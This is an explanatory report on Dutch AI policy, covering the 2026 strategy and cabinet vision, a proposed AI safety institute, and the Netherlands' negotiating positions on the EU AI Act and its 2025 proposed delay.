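The strategy describes severe risks more vaguely than the 2024 vision but goes further on institutions. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks and systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but omits the vision's warnings about viruses and the impossibility of verifying a model's objectives. The government wants to explore "compute governance", meaning oversight of the computing infrastructure behind powerful AI, with like-minded countries. It also plans to seek ties with an international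 network for testing advanced AI and to examine whether a Dutch AI safety institute would be desirable and feasible.

According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), Prime Minister Rob Jetten said on 17 September 2026 that he wanted the Netherlands to have an AI safety institute, as other European countries do.

### The November 2026 vision

On 6 November 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the minister for the digital economy, sent parliament the Dutch government's new vision covering AI as a whole, the *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its subtitle translates as "choosing AI for everyone". The *Kabinetsvisie* begins by describing AI as a fast-moving, disruptive technology that is already changing society, the economy, work, government and national security. According to the vision, choices made now will determine the country's position and how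 much influence it keeps over the technology.

Influence here means the Netherlands' influence over technology that others supply. This is separate from catastrophic risk, which concerns whether people can control an AI system at all. A country could build all its own models and still be unable to control them, or it could depend on foreign models that behave well.

*Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a 28-page letter that includes a good deal of foreign policy. The cabinet wants to work with other EU countries and with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, while keeping relations with the United States and China stable. The Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. Aerdts described the aim in terms the coalition could have used: nurses with more time for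 patients, entrepreneurs who can grow, and technology that helps with major problems. The article mentions neither human-centric AI nor AIC4NL, but a short news report leaves out most of such a long letter.

The main safety measure is the institute, on which the cabinet was more cautious than Jetten had been. The cabinet is still exploring whether to set one up on the model of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. An advisory report is due in December 2026. Such an institute could give the Netherlands some expertise of its own on the problem described in the 2024 vision, that nobody can verify a model's objectives. It could not solve that problem by itself, and its value would depend on whether developers gave it access to their models.

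The vision's funding drew the sharpest criticism. Gore-Langton reports that the 120 million euros is for Dutch participation in an EU-wide AI project and that the cabinet had already set it aside in September. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) instead presents the vision as an investment in infrastructure, safety and help for smaller companies, to reduce dependence on big tech. The vision contains no other funding figure. It calls for "targeted and structural investment" in infrastructure, talent and research without giving amounts, and leaves plans for computing power and data centres to the first quarter of 2027. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, called it "a toothless tiger" and said that AI could not be a top priority without a budget. His criticism is fair on the published figures, since even the reduced AiNed programme has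 a larger budget, though spread over several years.

Civil society critics have also objected that a narrow set of interests shaped the new vision. The open letter of December 2025 contained a related criticism of that year's investment plans, including the AI Delta Plan. On the day the vision came out, the cabinet also sent parliament a formal response to that plan and to Europe2031, a report on what could happen if Europe's AI strategy lacks ambition. In the Dutch government's *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), the minister thanks the initiators of both and summarises their shared message that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future.

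That is close to the opening of the vision, so the critics have some reason for suspicion, but the evidence is weak. Concern about dependence on foreign technology was already in the 2024 vision, and a polite reply does not show that the cabinet adopted anyone's proposals. The promise of AI "for everyone" does not answer the objection either. An account of whom the cabinet consulted and what it changed as a result would be a better answer. The 2024 vision at least has an appendix on how the government made it.

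## What did the Netherlands want from the EU AI Act?

The Dutch cabinet supported the AI Act from the start and mostly tried to make it clearer, cheaper to comply with and easier to supervise. It wanted stronger protection in some areas, such as against the manipulation of vulnerable people, but opposed a complete ban on facial recognition in public places. In late 2023 it backed binding rules for the models behind chatbots, while France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on self-regulation. When the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, the cabinet asked for a shorter delay.

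### The first assessment

The cabinet set out its position on the proposed AI Act on 31 May 2021 in a BNC fiche, the standard assessment it sends to parliament for each new Commission proposal. In this document, the Staten-Generaal's *Fiche 2*, it welcomed the proposal and the principle that requirements should get stricter as risk grows. It argued that such rules create the conditions for human-centric and safe AI, and so let society use the technology's economic and social opportunities. It also hoped the EU could set the standard for the rest of the world.

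This argument, which the cabinet made two years before the 2023 manifesto, is close to the coalition's argument that responsibility and competitiveness go together. The Commission argued much the same. It expected trust to increase demand for AI, and did not expect companies to move production abroad, since foreign providers would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the EU. The cabinet asked the Commission to report later on how the law had affected competitiveness.

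The cabinet's first objection was to the definition of AI, which covered classical statistics, decision trees and search methods as well as machine learning. It warned that every algorithmic information system could count as AI, including many that nobody regarded as AI, and that the paperwork could become heavy. For example, a municipality that sorted benefit applications with a simple decision tree might have to meet the same requirements as one that used a self-learning system.

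By October the cabinet had softened its position. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), a record of the House of Representatives' written questions and the government's answers, ministers wrote that they understood the broad approach, because the risk to people matters more than how advanced the algorithm is, but were still considering a sharper definition. The October view is more convincing, since a crude formula that wrongly stops someone's benefits does as much damage as a neural network that makes the same mistake.

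The cabinet also could not tell exactly which systems the bans covered, or who counted as a "provider", the party with most of the duties. A public body that built a system for its own use might be one, and would then have to carry out a conformity assessment, a check before use that the system meets the requirements. The cabinet doubted that this procedure, which comes from product law, would work for every government service.

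The cabinet agreed with the Commission that police use of live biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, seriously infringes fundamental rights and that the law should restrict it as far as possible. But the cabinet could imagine a few future cases in which the police would need the technology.

The cabinet also objected, less prominently, to the Commission's proposal to give itself indefinite authority to amend parts of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses. The cabinet agreed that the law had to keep up with the technology, but wanted this authority to expire unless the member states let it continue.

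### The cost of compliance

The Commission estimated that an average AI system cost 170,000 euros to develop, and that a developer would spend about 10,000 euros, or 5.9 percent of that amount, to make a high-risk system comply. The fiche gives "roughly 4 to 5%" without audit costs, which would be 6,800 to 8,500 euros. The 10,000 euros may include some audit costs that the percentage leaves out, but the cabinet did not show its calculation.

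Both figures leave out costs that matter more than the gap between them. The cabinet noted that audit costs were hard to estimate and that the Commission had not counted losses from delay while a company waits for an assessment. Organisations that use a high-risk system would also pay 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year, again excluding audits. Over five years that is 25,000 to 40,000 euros, several times the developer's one-off cost.

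The cabinet therefore thought the Commission's cost estimates were rather low. It worried about small companies and start-ups, and expected a relatively large effect on the public sector, where many of the listed high-risk uses are. When MPs from the liberal VVD asked what the 10,000-euro figure was based on, ministers referred them to the Commission's impact assessment and promised to study the costs for small Dutch firms. They also cited a Commission consultation in which more than three-quarters of the companies did not mention compliance costs as a potential problem.

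The cabinet was just as sceptical of the Commission's estimate that a national supervisor would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on what a country already had. It called the estimate too optimistic, which was reasonable because the law covers toys and machinery as well as schools, courts and border control.

To limit the burden, the cabinet supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test a system under a supervisor's guidance before releasing it. It wanted clear criteria for who could take part. The sandboxes fitted what the cabinet called a "learning approach" to regulation, using experiments and pilots to learn which rules work.

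### Where the cabinet wanted more protection

In September 2021 the Rathenau Institute sent parliament seven points on which it thought the proposal should be stricter. The cabinet replied a month later in *Reactie op Rathenau Instituut* (Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues, 2021). It agreed that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities should protect more groups than children and people with disabilities, and said it would take this position into the negotiations.

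They also partly agreed on emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice. The proposal treated it as high-risk only in policing, asylum, migration and border control. European privacy law does not always fill the gap, because some of these systems do not process biometric or other specially protected data. The ministers therefore thought stricter conditions might be necessary in other areas, possibly through a change to the high-risk list.

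The institute also wanted developers to give better evidence that high-risk systems work and benefit society. The ministers called this a good point but promised only to consider it. This was arguably the institute's most important suggestion, because a system that does not work infringes people's rights without any benefit.

The institute and the ministers disagreed mainly about biometric identification in public places, which the institute wanted to ban for everyone, not only the police. The ministers considered a general ban neither necessary nor desirable. They argued that a use could still be illegal even if the AI Act did not forbid it. Privacy law already left companies little room for facial recognition, and a public body needed a specific legal basis to use it. The Commission had confirmed to them that the exceptions in the Act would not give the Dutch police such a basis.

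That argument is sound for the Netherlands, as long as Dutch law stays strict. It is less reassuring about other countries, as the cabinet later recognised. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (October 2023), the cabinet wrote that the exceptions the member states wanted were still too broad. One would have allowed live identification of suspects for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law. The cabinet wanted to delete it because a country could criminalise a sexual orientation and then use facial recognition to find people. It also wanted to require an "imminent" threat to life and remove threats to "health" as a ground.

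The cabinet was less strict on predictive policing than the European Parliament, which wanted to ban it. The cabinet thought the authorities could use risk assessments fairly with enough safeguards, and proposed adding all such systems to the high-risk category. This would still have made the category considerably broader than in the member states' text.

The cabinet also wanted to require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system had played a part in a decision about them, as the House had requested. According to a report published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the Netherlands raised this with the other member states but did not get it into their common position. The Directie Europese en Internationale Zaken (2022) told parliament that the Netherlands nevertheless planned to support that position in December 2022. The Netherlands kept pressing for the requirement in the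 final negotiations.

| What the cabinet wanted | What the 2024 Act contains |
|---|---|
| A sharper definition of AI | No list of techniques; a system must infer how to produce its output |
| Protection for more vulnerable groups | Also covers people in a vulnerable social or economic situation |
| Possibly stricter rules on emotion recognition | A ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; high-risk elsewhere |
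| Narrower exceptions for live identification | Requires an imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist threat; a fixed list of crimes for suspects |
| Predictive policing as high-risk | A ban if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits; otherwise high-risk |
| A duty to inform people about decisions | Included for most listed high-risk uses |
| Recommendation algorithms as high-risk | Not on the list |

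*Dutch aims in 2021–2023 and the final text.*

The cabinet got most of what it wanted, and the Act goes further than it asked on emotion recognition and predictive policing. But this doesn't show how much influence the Netherlands had, because the European Parliament wanted several of the same changes and had a vote on the law.

### General-purpose models

By 2023 the Parliament and the member states disagreed about how to regulate general-purpose models. The Parliament proposed direct duties for developers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained with a lot of computing power on broad data. The member states instead proposed requirements for general-purpose systems that could be used for a high-risk purpose, and the Commission would work out the details later. A provider could avoid these requirements by prohibiting high-risk use in good faith.

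In October 2023 the cabinet preferred the member states' definition, because one based on how developers build a model could soon be out of date. It also saw a gap in the Parliament's text, which did not regulate an organisation that used a general-purpose system for a high-risk task without modifying it. For example, the text could leave out an employer that asked an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants.

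The cabinet also accepted that some complex systems create risks whatever people use them for. It wanted developers to share more information with the companies that build on their models, and argued that this would make innovation easier for those companies without slowing the developers down. For the most complex systems it mentioned several options, including "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, external audits and checks by supervisors.

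Six weeks later it was much firmer. France, Germany and Italy had meanwhile come out in favour of self-regulation for foundation models, and MPs of the liberal party D66 asked the cabinet to promise that it would not accept this. The answer of 1 December, in a later *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023) of the Tweede Kamer, contained these demands:

- clear definitions that would not soon be out of date;
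- transparency requirements for all foundation models;
- preferably a duty to analyse and reduce risks, at least for providers of larger and more complex models that could cause systemic risk;
- strong supervision at European level.

The cabinet wrote that codes of practice alone were not enough, though they could spell out legal requirements if a supervisor was able to enforce them. Earlier, it had seen self-regulation as one possible solution. The three countries' position probably forced it to choose, but the cabinet gave no reason for the change.

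The cabinet used "systemic risk" in a sense close to the Act's, including risks to public safety and human rights. It did not mention loss of human control in that answer, so its position covers some catastrophic risks but does not show that the cabinet was considering all of them.

A week later the negotiators reached a deal on the transparency and systemic-risk duties now in the Act, with codes of practice that help companies comply with the law but do not replace it. The cabinet lost on one point, because the rules apply to models as well as systems, as the Parliament had wanted. The result was still close to the December demands, which explains why the vision on generative AI endorsed it in January 2024.

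The cabinet was particularly pleased that the Act put the supervision of general-purpose models at EU level. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), it wrote that it had worked hard with other countries to achieve this. These models can affect the whole EU, and checking them takes specialist knowledge and money that are better shared between countries. The Commission's AI Office now supervises them.

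The Dutch position also made commercial sense. Dutch companies mostly build on other companies' models, so they benefit from information about those models and bear few of the developers' costs. The cabinet made a similar argument, less bluntly, in its point about easier innovation further down the chain.

### The proposal to delay

On 19 November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the European Commission proposed changing the Act in its *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2025). It explained that countries were late in appointing supervisors and that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It therefore wanted the rules to start once it had decided that enough standards or other support existed, or by a final deadline at the latest. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, that deadline would be 2 December 2027 instead of 2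 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU laws regulate, it would be 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission also wanted to drop the duty to register systems used in a high-risk area when their provider has concluded that they are not high-risk because they do only limited or procedural tasks. It expected all its changes to the Act to save 297 to 433 million euros.

The cabinet responded on 12 December in the Tweede Kamer's *Fiche* (2025). It supported simpler rules, for example on quality management in small companies, but only if the aims of the law stayed intact. It preferred fixed dates because companies could not plan around a Commission decision that might come at any time. If a delay for the listed uses was necessary, it suggested nine months, which would have moved the start to early May 2027.

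The cabinet also wanted to keep the registration duty for providers that decide their own systems are not high-risk. These providers avoid the other requirements, and without registration a supervisor may never learn that their systems exist. This was one of the cabinet's better arguments, because the provider that benefits from the exemption also decides whether it applies. The cabinet added that scrapping the duty would save companies little.

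The Commission had not made an impact assessment because it considered its changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. The cabinet disagreed, saying that the omission made it hard to judge the effects on costs and fundamental rights. The House's committee on digital affairs had asked a temporary committee to advise on legal certainty and the protection of fundamental rights during a delay, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026). Questions published by the Tweede Kamer also included a request that the cabinet seek a fuller justification from the Commission.

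By March 2026 the cabinet expected to get much of what it wanted from the other member states. State secretary Aerdts (2026) wrote to the House in *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* that the member states would probably keep the registration duty, choose fixed dates, and allow companies to process sensitive personal data to detect bias only where strictly necessary. But there was too little support for a shorter delay.

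The cabinet was positive about this compromise anyway and asked the senate to lift a reservation that prevented it from saying so in Brussels. The European Parliament still had to take a position and negotiate before the compromise could become law. The Council presidency aimed to have the changes in force by August 2026, when the first high-risk rules would otherwise apply.

### Supervision in the Netherlands

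The Netherlands has to settle by law who supervises compliance with the Act. In 2021 the Commission proposed giving countries three months to arrange this. The Dutch cabinet asked for "(much)" more time, because it had to choose the authorities, divide the tasks and probably pass a law.

The Netherlands wanted several supervisors instead of one. Someone who checks an AI system used for hospital triage has to understand medicine as well as algorithms, and supervision of AI in the courts had to stay within the judiciary to protect its independence. D66 MPs asked whether supervisors might then shift responsibility to each other when something went wrong. The cabinet relied on cooperation and had set up consultations between the digital supervisors. These may work for sharing knowledge, but they do not determine who has to act when a system falls under two supervisors.

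In December 2025, four months after the Act's deadline for naming national authorities, the cabinet was still preparing the implementing bill, so the Netherlands contributed to the problem that the Commission cited as a reason for delay. The cabinet had predicted in 2021 that the work would take a long time, but this still left citizens without a clear place to complain.

### The coalition and the Act

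The coalition's best-documented contribution was to explain the law. In August 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, the coalition (NL AIC) published *Overzicht veelgestelde vragen met betrekking tot de regel- en wetgeving van AI*, a guide that answers fourteen questions, including what the Act regulates, who is liable for damage and whether a company may train AI on personal data.

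The guide explains the AI Act rather than taking a position on it. It does not ask for a different definition of AI or for narrower bans. It gives remote biometric identification in public places as an example of a banned use but does not mention the exceptions under negotiation. It also does not mention general-purpose models, though the Parliament had already proposed rules for them.

The coalition's guide does make one political statement, that a regulatory framework alone "is not enough" and the Netherlands would also have to invest heavily in human-centric AI. The coalition had an interest in this, since AiNed was such an investment. The guide also presents the Act as a way to increase trust and stimulate innovation, as the cabinet had done in 2021, but it attributes that aim to the Commission.

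The manifesto of the same month asked for laws with room for experiment, which resembles the cabinet's support for sandboxes. The cabinet put its support on paper first, when its fiche welcomed the sandboxes in the Commission's 2021 proposal. An earlier version of the manifesto or a conversation with the ministry could still have influenced the cabinet. In October 2021 the cabinet promised to consult "the necessary stakeholders" about the costs for small companies, but its answer did not name them.
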